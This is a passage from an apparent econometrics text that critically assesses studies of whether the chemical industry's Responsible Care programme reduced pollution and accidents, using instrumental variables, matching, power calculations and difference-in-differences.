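Y = β₀ + δM̂ + β₁x + u

The terms v and u are the unrecorded factors that affect joining and pollution, respectively. Self-selection means that v and u are related, so actual membership is correlated with u. Predicted membership depends only on Z and x, so if Z is unrelated to u, the prediction is too. The coefficient δ is then an estimate of the programme's effect.

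In an invented example, firms with headquarters near the association's office join more often because their managers can easily attend its meetings. Of the nearby firms, 40 percent join, compared with 20 percent of the distant ones. Nearby firms emit 96 pounds on average and distant firms 100. If distance matters only because it affects joining, the extra 20 percent of firms that joined must account for the whole gap of 4 pounds, so the effect per joining firm is

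(96 − 100) / (0.40 − 0.20) = −20 pounds

The division also magnifies errors. If nearby firms would have emitted 2 pounds less anyway, perhaps because local inspectors are stricter, the true effect is −10, half the estimate. The less an instrument affects joining, the smaller the denominator and the more a small violation of the exclusion restriction biases the estimate.

In the example, the −20 is the average effect on firms that join only if they are nearby, which economists call compliers. They make up about 20 percent of firms. Another 20 percent would join wherever they were and 60 percent would never join, so the estimate doesn't measure the programme's effect on either group. This assumes that being nearby doesn't put any firm off joining. The average effect on compliers equals the average effect on all members only if the programme works equally well, on average, for firms that would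 have joined anyway.

### Six predictors of membership

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assembled data on 2,735 chemical plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. They measured pollution intensity, meaning a plant's toxicity-weighted air emissions divided by its number of employees. In simplified form, their equation for plant j in year t is

y_jt = ρ·y_j,t−1 + δ·M_jt + β·x_jt + u_jt

where y is the logarithm of pollution intensity and M is 1 if the plant's owner belongs to Responsible Care. Last year's pollution is in the equation because plants keep the same equipment for years. The x variables include the size of the plant and the firm, the sub-industry, the year and the make-up of the surrounding neighbourhood.

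Much of the study relies on the fact that companies decide whether to join, while pollution happens at individual plants. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper or more useful to Dow, and if Dow joins, all of its plants become members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reason that pressure in New Jersey would not directly make Dow cut pollution at a plant in Louisiana. The first three instruments in the table therefore leave out the plant under study.

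| Instrument | Why it might affect joining |
|---|---|
| Share of pollution at the firm's other plants that falls under strict federal technology standards | The firm must cut this pollution anyway, so the programme's code costs it less |
| How dirty the other plants' sub-industries are | Cuts may be harder to make, or easy ones may remain |
| Education, poverty, race and urban density around the other plants, and whether local air breaks federal limits | Neighbours and regulators may press the firm to join |
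| Share of other plants in the same sub-industry that are in the programme | Competitors' membership creates pressure to join |
| The firm's membership in the previous year | Staying in is easier than joining, and leaving looks bad |
| The firm's membership of the association in 1988 and 1989, before the programme applied | The firm already valued the association's lobbying and publicity |

Firms with only one plant have no instruments based on other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore used all six types of instrument on the 12,705 plant-year observations from firms with several plants, and only the last three types on the full sample of 18,850. They estimated the model with GMM, which is related to the two-stage procedure but is more precise when pollution is much more erratic at some plants than at others.

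### What the working paper found

The table compares their estimates of δ with those from an ordinary regression, which does not correct for self-selection. An estimate of 0.05 means that members' pollution intensity was about 5 percent higher than that of similar non-members. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Ordinary regression | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| All plants | 0.24 (0.06) | 0.05 (0.03) |
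| Plants of firms with several plants | 0.22 (0.07) | 0.03 (0.03) |

With instruments, neither estimate is statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for all plants runs from a 2 percent cut to a 12 percent rise. The rises of 7 to 9 percent in the paper's summary come from splitting the years into shorter periods. Three of the six period estimates are significant at the 10 percent level and none at the 5 percent level, so this is weak evidence that the programme did harm.

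Gamper-Rabindran and Finger conclude that Responsible Care cut members' pollution by at most 2 percent, but that limit applies only to a single year's effect. As in Vidovic and Khanna's model of 33/50, the effect builds up from year to year, and here ρ is about 0.9. After ten years, a 2 percent cut each year would leave pollution about 12 percent lower, while a 12 percent rise each year would more than double it. The data are therefore consistent with both a moderate benefit and a very large harm.

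According to a footnote, average pollution intensity fell by 11.8 percent a year among members and 2.6 percent a year among non-members between 1990 and 2000, or about 70 percent against 23 percent over the decade. But a few extremely dirty plants dominate these averages, since the standard deviation of pollution intensity is ten times its mean. The regression uses logarithms, so it gives each plant's percentage change equal weight. It also accounts for dirtier plants tending to improve faster, which matters because members' plants were dirtier to begin with.

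The two columns of the table differ a lot, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that firms which found it hard to cut pollution joined to look green. Their other results make this less convincing. The second column also changes two things, because they used an instrument for last year's pollution (pollution two years earlier) as well as for membership. If reported pollution is noisy, an ordinary regression adjusts too little for how dirty a plant already was and attributes part of the lasting gap to membership.

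In another version, they gave each plant its own constant and left out last year's pollution. The ordinary estimate was then 0.13 and the instrumented one 0.11. So most of the drop from 0.24 to 0.05 probably comes from how they treated past pollution, and correcting for self-selection may have had little effect.

They also allowed the effect to vary between plants, because some economists expect a core of members to clean up to keep a programme credible while the rest do nothing. Dirtier plants did better under the programme than cleaner ones. On their rounded figures, the programme's estimated effect switches from raising pollution to cutting it at about seven times the typical pollution intensity. They calculated that if the 884 plants outside the programme in 1999 had joined, 377 would have polluted significantly more and only 17 significantly less. Most of the variation between plants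 comes from one estimated slope, so these counts are not independent evidence from hundreds of plants.

### The published version

The version of the study that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms over the same years. They now estimated that members' toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9 percent higher than that of statistically equivalent non-members, and that members' pollution intensity was 15.1 percent higher. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year.

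The article's sample has 543 more plants than the working paper's, and its abstract no longer lists the previous year's membership among the instruments. The article also cites several works, absent from the working paper's references, on estimating models in which each year's outcome depends on the previous year's. It may therefore handle past pollution differently. The abstract does not separate the effects of these changes.

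Dropping the previous year's membership probably does not explain the new result by itself, because doing so in the working paper left the estimate for all plants at 0.05. The handling of past pollution is a more likely explanation. An effect of 5 percent a year, carried forward at the old rate, would reach 15.9 percent after between three and four years. If the published figure measures a longer-run effect, the results of the two versions differ less than they appear to.

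Finger and Gamper-Rabindran summarized their pollution findings in milder terms than the new number. Their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which used a different instrument, cited the accepted pollution article as showing that members' plants "did not reduce" their toxic releases.

A real increase is plausible. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections do not depend on a plant's current performance, so the difference looks like a reward for membership, although members were no less likely to be inspected overall. A manager who expects less scrutiny may spend less on pollution control.

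Even a perfect instrument identifies only the effect of joining on the pollution that plants report, so better reporting by members would produce the same estimate.

### Whether the instruments are valid

The instruments in the working paper easily pass the usual test of the first condition. A common statistic for instrument strength was 2,025 for all plants, and anything above 13 counts as strong. But nearly all of this strength comes from the previous year's membership. Without it, the statistic falls to 62 for all plants. For firms with several plants, it falls from 726 to 21, just above the threshold of 19 for that case, even though the instruments based on other plants are still included. None of the reported versions relies on the other-plant instruments alone.

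#### Earlier membership

For an otherwise average plant, having been in the programme the year before raises the predicted chance of membership from 1.7 percent to 91 percent, so past membership is almost a copy of current membership. If a firm joined in 1995 because its plants were ageing, they were still ageing in 1996, and using 1995 membership as the instrument does not remove the effect of ageing from the 1996 comparison. Controlling for last year's pollution helps with differences in pollution levels, but it does not remove the bias if older plants also improve more slowly.

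Last year's membership may also have delayed effects on pollution. A plant might order equipment to comply with the code and start using it two years later. The model lets earlier membership affect current pollution only through last year's pollution, which the equipment had not yet changed, so the estimate mixes the effects of several years of membership. This problem matters less than the persistent reasons for joining, since anyone judging whether the programme works would want to count the delayed effects.

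Association membership in 1988 and 1989 has a clear advantage as an instrument, because firms that joined before the programme applied to them were mostly not choosing the programme. But it separates the groups sharply. Firms that belonged to the association then account for 89 percent of the observations of members' plants and 5 percent of those of non-members' plants. The association was a lobbying body, and the firms that most needed a lobbyist may have been those with the most hazardous processes or the most to lose from new laws. Such differences could affect a plant's rate of improvement for many years.

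This instrument also affects which firms the study's estimate applies to. The compliers are firms that were in Responsible Care only because they already belonged to the association. Some of them probably accepted the codes to keep the benefit of the association's lobbying. A firm that joined later because it wanted the codes might have responded better.

#### The sub-industry and the firm's other plants

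The share of a sub-industry that participates in the programme avoids some of these problems because it depends on other firms' decisions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger control for permanent differences between sub-industries and for changes that affect every plant in a given year. Their main model does not control for changes that affect only one sub-industry, such as a campaign against the makers of a particular pesticide, which could push firms both to join and to clean up.

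The other-plant instruments fail if techniques move between plants with the same owner. If pressure in New Jersey led Dow's engineers there to recover a solvent they used to vent, and they explained the method to their colleagues in Louisiana, that pressure would cut pollution in Louisiana independently of Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explicitly assume that a new process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to cut pollution at the firm's others.

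That assumption is hard to reconcile with the theory that members of a programme share methods that work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger themselves suggest that such sharing may explain why the dirtiest members improved. If competitors teach each other how to cut pollution, plants in the same company very likely do too.

If a firm's plants share pollution-control techniques, the estimate could be biased in either direction. In one version of the first stage, firms whose other plants released more of the strictly regulated pollutants were more likely to join Responsible Care. If those plants passed on what they learned, the plant under study would be both cleaner and more likely to be a member, making the programme look better than it is. In another version, firms with more plants in areas that broke federal air limits were less likely to join, so shared techniques would make the programme look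 worse than it is. A company with a fixed budget for pollution control might also spend it where the pressure is greatest and neglect its other plants.

Vidovic and colleagues used the same approach with different instruments, the number of other plants the firm owned and those plants' releases to the air. The releases are a riskier choice, because the programme is supposed to change them. Vidovic and colleagues excluded the number of plants from their pollution equation, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had included it in theirs and found that firms with more plants had significantly lower pollution intensity. Vidovic and colleagues adjusted for permanent differences between plants, which reduces this conflict but does not remove it.

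### Why the tests cannot settle it

A researcher with more instruments than needed can run an over-identification test. Each instrument could produce its own estimate of the programme's effect, and the test asks whether these estimates differ by more than chance. With two instruments, large samples would give

δ̂₁ = δ + b₁ and δ̂₂ = δ + b₂

where each b is the instrument's direct effect on pollution divided by its effect on joining. A valid instrument has b = 0. The researcher can observe the difference between the estimates, which is b₁ − b₂, but not b₁ or b₂ separately. If both estimates are wrong by the same amount, they agree perfectly.

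The test showed no sign of a problem in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study. The p-value was close to 1 for all plants and 0.6 for firms with several plants, and only a value below 0.05 would have been a warning. For all plants, however, the three instruments were last year's membership, membership before the programme and the membership of similar plants. If members differ from non-members in some lasting way that nobody recorded, all three instruments probably reflect that difference, so their agreement is not very reassuring.

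Comparing these with the other-plant instruments would be more informative, because the other-plant instruments depend on different facts. But they predict joining so weakly that their separate estimates would be very imprecise, and a large difference could be mistaken for chance. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid, though they also offer this one as a check on their assumption that techniques do not spread between a firm's plants.

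Data from 1987 and 1988, before Responsible Care began, allow a more direct check. Pressure on a firm's other plants could not yet have pushed the firm into the programme. If that pressure already predicted lower pollution at the plant under study, it must have worked through some other route, such as shared engineers or a shared budget. Finding no such relationship would be weaker evidence against other routes, because those were the first years for which plants filed reports.

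## Matching plants and counting rare accidents

There are reasons to doubt every instrument for Responsible Care membership, and therefore the estimates that rely on them. Matching does not need an instrument. It compares members with non-members that have similar recorded characteristics and uses the non-members' outcomes as the counterfactual. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used both methods in their 2013 study of industrial accidents, which they describe as the first to test whether self-regulation reduces them. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants using an instrument and 0.66 using matching.

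### How matching works

The ideal match for a member plant is a non-member with the same size, products, neighbours and safety record. Such a match rarely exists when there are a dozen characteristics to compare. Propensity-score matching combines the characteristics into one number, the plant's estimated chance of being a member.

The evaluator usually estimates this chance with a logit model:

e = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·x)))

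Here e is the propensity score, x stands for the plant's recorded characteristics, and a and b take the values that best predict which plants are members. The evaluator pairs each member with the non-member whose score is closest, and drops members that have no close match. The evaluator then checks balance by comparing the two matched groups on every recorded characteristic. A common rule of thumb is that their averages should differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If they differ by more, the evaluator revises the model and matches again. Finally, the evaluator subtracts each non-member's outcome from its matched member's outcome and averages the differences.

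The four plants below are invented. Their scores depend only on size, with a = −2 and b = 0.2 for every hundred employees.

| Plant | Member | Employees | Score | Accidents in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1,400 | 0.69 | 4 |
| B | Yes | 1,200 | 0.60 | 2 |
| C | No | 1,300 | 0.65 | 5 |
| D | No | 100 | 0.14 | 0 |

Matching pairs both members, A and B, with C, because the other non-member, D, is a tiny plant that resembles neither of them. A had one accident fewer than C, and B had three fewer, so the estimated effect of membership is two fewer accidents per plant. Without matching, the members average 3 accidents and the non-members 2.5, which makes the programme seem slightly harmful.

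The score is useful when there are many characteristics to match on, because members and non-members with the same score should be alike on average in all the characteristics used to calculate it. When size is the only characteristic, the score adds nothing to matching on size directly.

The method assumes that the evaluator has measured everything that affects both joining and accidents. Suppose C's pipes are 40 years old, A and B have new ones, and no database records pipe age. With new pipes, C might have had only two accidents. The programme would then have added one accident per member instead of preventing two. The balance check would not reveal this because it covers only recorded characteristics.

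### What counts as an accident

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 chemical plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They linked the plants' TRI reports to accident records kept by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Employers have to report such accidents to OSHA within eight hours, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014).

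The data include only 304 accidents, 110 of them fatal, in 23,780 plant-years, each covering one plant in one year. Deaths are harder to fudge than estimates of emissions, though the employer still files the report. The definition of an accident also leaves out some serious events, such as an explosion that destroys a building and puts two workers in hospital.

Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at non-members' plants. Members also owned larger and more hazardous plants, so this gap is weak evidence of the programme's effect.

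The instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, for which federal law requires strict controls. As in the pollution study, a firm bound by those rules should face a smaller extra cost if it joins. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the rules affect accidents only through membership, because incinerating vapours is a separate task from preventing falls or pressure build-up in a vessel. Chronic exposure to toxic chemicals can also kill workers, but usually years later, so those deaths would not appear in the accident records.

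They estimated joining and accidents together with a bivariate probit, a model of two yes-or-no outcomes that allows the unrecorded causes of one to be related to those of the other. The table compares the results with the raw difference.

| Method | Members' accidents without the programme, per 100 plants a year | Effect of membership |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison with non-members | 1.12 | +0.47 |
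| Matching | about 2.25 | −0.66 |
| Instrument | 4.31 | −2.99 |

Matching gives an estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented by the programme. Adding this to the members' actual rate gives 2.25, the estimated rate without the programme. The estimated reduction is therefore about 29 percent with matching, compared with 69.3 percent with the instrumental estimate.

### Why the estimates differ

If members' plants are more dangerous in ways that no database records, matching compares them with non-members' plants that were safer to begin with, and so understates the programme's benefit. The bivariate probit can allow for this. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the unrecorded factors that made firms more likely to join also made their plants more likely to have accidents, although the result was significant only at the 10 percent level.

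Hidden danger of this kind is plausible because the accident study measured a plant's hazards by its pollution compared with others in its line of business. A plant that stores tonnes of pressurised gas without leaking any would look harmless. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data*, used a better measure, based on how much of each dangerous chemical a site stores. Every doubling above the quantity at which the EPA's accident-prevention rule applies adds one point to the site's score. But sites first reported these quantities around 1999, too late for most of the accident study.

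Still, for the instrumental estimate to be right, members' plants must have been much more dangerous than non-members' in ways the data don't capture. Members' plants had about 126 accidents over the whole period, and the model implies that they would have had about 340 without the programme. Non-members had 178 accidents in twice as many plant-years.

The model's figures have a more serious problem. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reran the model on a subset of 212 accidents that involved process failures, such as leaks and fires, or breaches of rules related to the Responsible Care codes. The model's estimate of members' accident rate without the programme is 6.70 per 100 plants a year for this subset, but 4.31 for all accidents. The rate for a subset can't exceed the rate for all accidents, so at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

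The estimates are also imprecise. The effect on all accidents is significant only at the 10 percent level. Averaged over all plants instead of just members' plants, the estimated effect is 1.8 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.0 fewer to 0.4 more. The matching estimate of 0.66 fewer is well inside that range, so the two methods may disagree partly by chance.

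Later work weakens the case for the larger figure. Li and colleagues mainly studied outside certification and found that it made no significant difference to accidents. They also ran a model much like the 2013 one on data for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership. They suggest that the programme may have worked only in its early years, or that non-members had caught up.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, repeated the analysis on a trimmed sample. Their estimate for 1995 to 2004, which overlaps with the 2013 study for seven years, suggested more accidents among members but was not significant. Firms with a larger share of hazardous air pollutants, the instrument, were somewhat less likely to join, whereas in the 2013 study they were more likely to. Li and colleagues had expected a negative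 relationship, reasoning that a firm already paying for strict controls would not want the extra costs of a voluntary programme. Their argument and the 2013 study's are both reasonable, but an instrument whose sign changes between two samples of the same industry is a weak basis for claiming a 69 percent reduction.

On a cautious reading, Responsible Care may have cut accidents modestly in the 1990s, by an amount closer to the matching estimate. Even that estimate is reliable only if the records captured how dangerous each plant was.

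Finger and Gamper-Rabindran valued the prevented accidents at between $180 million and $800 million a year, with the lower figure based on the matching estimate. For both figures, they assumed that each accident would have destroyed $26 million of property, an amount they took from studies of chemical and petrochemical accidents. That amount seems high, because their count of accidents includes any fall that kills a worker.

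### Safer plants that are no cleaner

A fall in accidents is consistent with Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's finding that members' pollution did not fall over the same years. Preventing accidents saves a firm money on insurance and liability, while cutting toxic releases that no law limits may not save it anything. Redesigning a process or treating its waste also takes capital, but managers can prevent some accidents just by being more attentive, and workers have good reason to cooperate.

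Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think Responsible Care supplies that attention through yearly reports that chief executives sign, peer pressure at regional meetings, and plants' audits of their own safety.

A programme can reduce accidents only if managers have been overlooking precautions that were worth taking. Otherwise non-members, who also pay for accidents, would already be taking the same precautions. Li and colleagues make a similar point to explain why certification had no effect on accidents. Managers do overlook such precautions, as at BP's Texas City refinery, where investigators blamed the 2005 explosion on cost-cutting and poor oversight by senior managers.

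Two other explanations don't involve attention. In 1992 OSHA introduced a standard for managing dangerous chemical processes. If it affected the most hazardous plants most, and members owned more of those plants, some of its benefit would look like an effect of membership. Fuller reporting by members could also have hidden a real cut in pollution, but it wouldn't have changed the number of deaths counted.

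### How many accidents an evaluator needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. To compare two groups of equal size at the 5 percent significance level, the number of plant-years needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the yearly chance of an accident at a plant without the programme and p₂ the chance with it. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

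If the starting rate is the instrumental study's 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year and a programme cuts it by a fifth, then p₁ is 0.0431, p₂ is 0.0345 and n is about 7,900. Over that many plant-years each, non-members would have about 340 accidents and members about 272, a gap of 68. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 24, so a study of this size would usually detect the effect, but a much smaller one would often miss it.

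A lower starting rate requires a larger study.

| Accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme | Where the rate comes from | Plant-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4.31 | Members without the programme, instrumental estimate | 7,900 |
| 2.25 | Members without the programme, matching estimate | 15,400 |
| 1.12 | Non-members, 1988–2001 | 31,200 |
| 0.64 | Non-members, 1995–2010 | 54,900 |

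In every row, the evaluator needs slightly more than 600 accidents in total. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 304, and Li and colleagues had 150 in 21,741 plant-years. In the later data, members' plants had seven accidents in 2006 and none in 2009. With so few accidents, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there was no effect.

A larger effect is much easier to detect. If Responsible Care really cut accidents from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants a year, a randomised experiment would need only about 480 plant-years in each group. The instrumental estimate barely reached the 10 percent level, even though its whole sample had 50 times as many plant-years as one of those groups. An instrument uses only the small part of the variation in membership that it can predict, so most of the information in the data goes unused.

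The formula also treats every plant-year as independent, but plants with the same owner share managers, budgets and habits. Statisticians call this clustering, and the usual correction multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the number of plant-years per firm and ρ is how strongly outcomes within a firm resemble one another. Member firms in the 2013 study had about 35 plant-years each. Even if ρ is only 0.02, the 7,900 becomes about 13,200.

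The United States has fewer than 100 nuclear power reactors. If half of them had stayed out of INPO, collecting the 7,900 plant-years needed in each group would take about 160 years, even if reactors had serious accidents as often as the model implies for chemical plants. At one serious accident per 1,000 reactor-years, collecting enough data would take about 7,000 years.

### Near-misses as substitutes

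Evaluators can instead count near-misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not, because they are far more common than accidents. American reactors had about 1.8 unplanned scrams each a year around 1990, and an evaluator could detect a 20 percent fall from that rate with about 200 reactor-years in each group. Fifty reactors in each group would provide that in four years.

Counting near-misses instead of accidents is a good way to measure a programme's effect only if the programme doesn't change how often near-misses become accidents. A programme that trains crews to respond well when something goes wrong would prevent accidents without reducing near-misses. One that eliminates minor faults could sharply reduce near-misses without making the rare combination of failures that destroys a plant any less likely.

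Evidence on whether frequent events predict rare ones is discouraging. Elliott and colleagues compared ordinary workplace injuries and illnesses with major accidents at 1,086 industrial sites between 1996 and 2000. Managers often use injuries, like near-misses, as an early sign of danger. At 53 of the sites, a chemical accident caused a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or heavy property damage. Those sites had injury rates 24 percent lower than the others.

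Low injury rates did not cause disasters. Petrochemical plants, for example, have relatively few injuries but many dangerous chemicals, while poultry processors have many injuries and relatively few dangerous chemicals. After adjusting for the amount of dangerous material at each site, the researchers found no significant relationship between injury rates and serious accidents. With only 53 serious cases, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and there was a hint that sites with the highest injury rates had more chemical accidents that hurt people. But the results do not support the idea that a low injury rate makes a major accident unlikely.

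BP's injury rates had been improving before the Texas City explosion, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The panel that investigated its American refineries concluded that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence that its processes were safe.

Near-miss counts also depend on people's willingness to report. In a survey of Transocean crews, taken weeks before the 2010 blowout on the company's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, about 46 percent felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. A programme that removed such fears would raise the number of reported near-misses, so it would appear to have made the rig more dangerous. Scrams are harder to hide, but most industries have no equivalent.

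### Fewer planned inspections

Li and Khanna found that Responsible Care members were less likely to get planned inspections from OSHA, which bears directly on accidents because OSHA regulates workplace safety. Members' overall chance of an inspection was no lower, which suggests that they got more of the other inspections, mostly prompted by accidents, complaints or referrals.

In *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, an earlier version of the study, Li and Khanna (2016) compared planned inspections with other types, using only inspections that took place. Accidents could distort this measure, because a plant with more of them would have more inspections of other types, and planned ones would make up a smaller share even if OSHA gave the plant no special treatment. But accidents can't account for much of the pattern. In the data Li and colleagues compiled, plants had roughly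 one inspection every 11 years and one accident every 145 years, so accidents triggered fewer than one inspection in ten.

Fewer inspections could lead to more accidents, because managers who expect no visit may let standards slip. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989) used data on 6,842 manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. Its estimates imply that 10 percent more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2 percent. At that rate, members who faced 20 percent fewer such inspections would have about 4 percent more accidents. This increase is small compared with the effects that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report, but it would offset part of a modest benefit from self-regulation.

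The adjustment for past inspections can also bias the comparison. If a member has had few inspections because of its membership, the model treats it as comparable to a non-member that has had few inspections because it gives no cause for concern. That non-member is probably safer than the member would have been outside the programme, so the comparison makes Responsible Care look worse than it is.

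Fewer inspections could also reduce the number of accidents that OSHA knows about, because an inspector might find a case in a plant's records that the employer never reported. With one inspection every 11 years, this probably happens too rarely to matter much. Leniency is a greater concern for the subset of 212 accidents, because an accident could be included when investigators cited a breach of certain safety rules. If investigators cited members less readily, members would have fewer accidents in the subset without being any safer. The instrumental estimate for the subset was a fall of 86 percent, the largest in the study.

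Fatal accidents are the hardest to hide, and their count doesn't depend on what the investigator decides to cite. The instrumental-variables estimate was that they fell from 1.10 to 0.50 per 100 plants a year, but the fall was not statistically significant.

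## Difference-in-differences and the 2005 certification rule

A hazard that no database records, such as old pipes, can bias a matched comparison. If the hazard stays the same from year to year, an evaluator can avoid this bias by comparing changes instead of levels. Difference-in-differences takes the change in members' outcomes and subtracts the change in non-members' outcomes over the same period. In 2005 the association that runs Responsible Care began to require outside audits of its members. Two teams of economists used the method to test whether the audits reduced emissions or accidents.

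### Subtracting one change from another

In the invented industry described earlier, members' average emissions fell from 100 pounds to 70, and non-members' fell from 60 to 48. Subtracting the non-members' 12-pound fall from the members' 30-pound fall gives an effect of −18 pounds, if members' emissions would otherwise have also fallen by 12 pounds, to 88.

The same figures produce a different estimate in percentage terms. Members' emissions fell by 30 percent and non-members' by 20 percent, so the effect is −10 percentage points. This comparison assumes that without the programme members would also have cut emissions by 20 percent, to 80 pounds, which makes the programme's effect −10 pounds.

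Economists call the assumption behind both versions parallel trends. In the notation where Y(0) is a firm's outcome without the programme, it is

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | member] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | non-member]

The evaluator can observe the right-hand side, but not the left, because members' Y_after(0) is the counterfactual.

Parallel trends can hold on one scale and fail on another. If a new law would have cut every firm's emissions by a fifth, members' emissions would have fallen from 100 pounds to 80 and non-members' from 60 to 48. The trends are then parallel in percentages but not in pounds, and a programme with no effect would seem to have cut members' emissions by 8 pounds. If the law would instead have cut every firm's emissions by 12 pounds, the trends are parallel in pounds but not in percentages. Members' emissions would have fallen by 12% and non-members' by 20%,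 so a programme with no effect would seem to have raised members' emissions by 8 percentage points.

Here the parallel-trends assumption can hold on both scales only if the two groups start at the same level or neither would have changed. Roth and Sant'Anna (2023), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, showed that it holds on every scale only in special cases, such as when group membership is as good as random. An evaluator therefore has to defend the choice of scale. For emissions, percentages are usually easier to defend, because a new law or a rise in solvent prices tends to affect plants roughly in proportion to how much they emit.

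### A rule that members did not choose one by one

A firm's reasons for joining a programme may be connected with its pollution. A change in the rules for existing members avoids part of this problem. The association approved compulsory third-party certification in June 2002, to start in 2005. Most members had joined years earlier, so they cannot have joined because of it. Comparing the change in pollution at their plants after 2005 with the change at non-members' plants removes any constant difference between the two groups, including any due to their reasons for joining, as long as those reasons did not also affect the trend.

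The comparison estimates only what audits added to a programme that firms already belonged to. If the estimate is zero, the programme may have worked well without audits, or it may have been ineffective with or without them.

The association had its own reasons for the change. In 1992 callers from the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, asked 192 Responsible Care plants nine questions about company policies. According to Li and colleagues, 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the test in 1998, after the association had introduced peer reviews, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information. Legal requirements had also grown. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988.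 Non-members therefore had to do most of those things too, which limited how much difference the programme could make.

### What the certificate checked

To get a certificate, a company had to let an accredited auditing firm examine its headquarters and a sample of its plants. It could choose between the association's own standard and a version combined with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Either way, the auditors checked whether the company had a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting failures. The company also had to show progress, but the standard did not require any particular level of emissions or accidents.

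Certification was stricter than the earlier peer review, which was not an audit and did not identify breaches of the law, but it still mostly checked inputs. A company could pass while one of its plants polluted more than neighbouring plants, as long as managers had noticed the problem and had a plan for it. Because auditors visited only a sample of plants, they may never have visited many of those that the evaluators count as certified.

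### Emissions after 2005

A 2019 paper by Vidovic and colleagues found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. The detailed figures below come from their December 2013 draft, which covers 935 plants, so the published figures may differ. All the plants belonged to firms with more than one plant, and 409 belonged to members.

The outcome is the total weight of listed chemicals a plant released to the air, not adjusted for toxicity. The draft begins with a simple comparison.

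| | Before 2005 | From 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, average pounds per plant | 190,000 | 120,000 | −37% |
| Non-members, average pounds per plant | 98,000 | 80,000 | −18% |
| Members, average logarithm | 9.289 | 8.674 | −0.615 |
| Non-members, average logarithm | 6.649 | 5.959 | −0.690 |

Members did better by about 58,000 pounds per plant on the unrounded figures, and Vidovic and colleagues found this gap significant at the 1 percent level. In logarithms, non-members did slightly better, but not significantly.

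This is partly because a large polluter cuts more pounds for the same percentage, which is the usual explanation. But members' average also fell by a larger percentage, and the rest of the difference comes from the largest plants. The average member plant released about 162,000 pounds a year over the whole period, but the median was under 16,000, so a few very large plants dominate the average in pounds but not in logarithms. The biggest member plants probably cut a lot, and the typical member plant did no better than the typical non-member.

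The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Vidovic and colleagues added one pound to every release figure. Chen and Roth (2024), in *Logs with Zeros?*, showed that the results of this common fix can depend on the unit of measurement. If a plant goes from zero to 1,349 pounds, the median for non-members, its adjusted logarithm rises by 7.2. If the researchers had measured in tons and added one ton, it would have risen by 0.5.

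The main model adds a constant for each plant, year effects and some characteristics that change over time. The estimated effect is −27,585 pounds per plant, with a standard error of 15,254, or +0.048 in logarithms, with a standard error of 0.092. The table shows the corresponding 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Effect of certification on a member plant's air releases | Estimate | 95% interval |
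|---|---|---|
| In pounds a year | −27,600 | −57,500 to +2,300 |
| In percent, from the logarithms | +5% | −12% to +26% |

The percentage interval rules out a cut of more than about 12 percent at a typical plant. The interval in pounds is compatible with a cut of nearly a third of what members would otherwise have released, and it nearly rules out an increase. The finding of "no discernible effect" therefore doesn't show that the audits left total pollution unchanged.

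Both intervals are probably too narrow. Vidovic and colleagues accounted for correlation between the same plant's results in different years, but not between plants owned by the same company. Companies decide on certification, and the 409 member plants belonged to only 102 companies.

The model's controls could hide a real effect. They include the parent firm's releases in the previous year and the plant's share of them, which multiply to give the plant's own releases in that year. If audits cut a plant's emissions in 2006, the model would control for the lower figure when estimating the effect for 2007, and the estimate would leave out part of the cut.

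### Effects that changed from year to year

Vidovic and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for each year. Adding up their coefficients gives these figures.

| Year | Effect in pounds per plant | Effect in percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | −18,000 | +10% |
| 2006 | −19,200 | +22% |
| 2007 | −23,300 | +24% |
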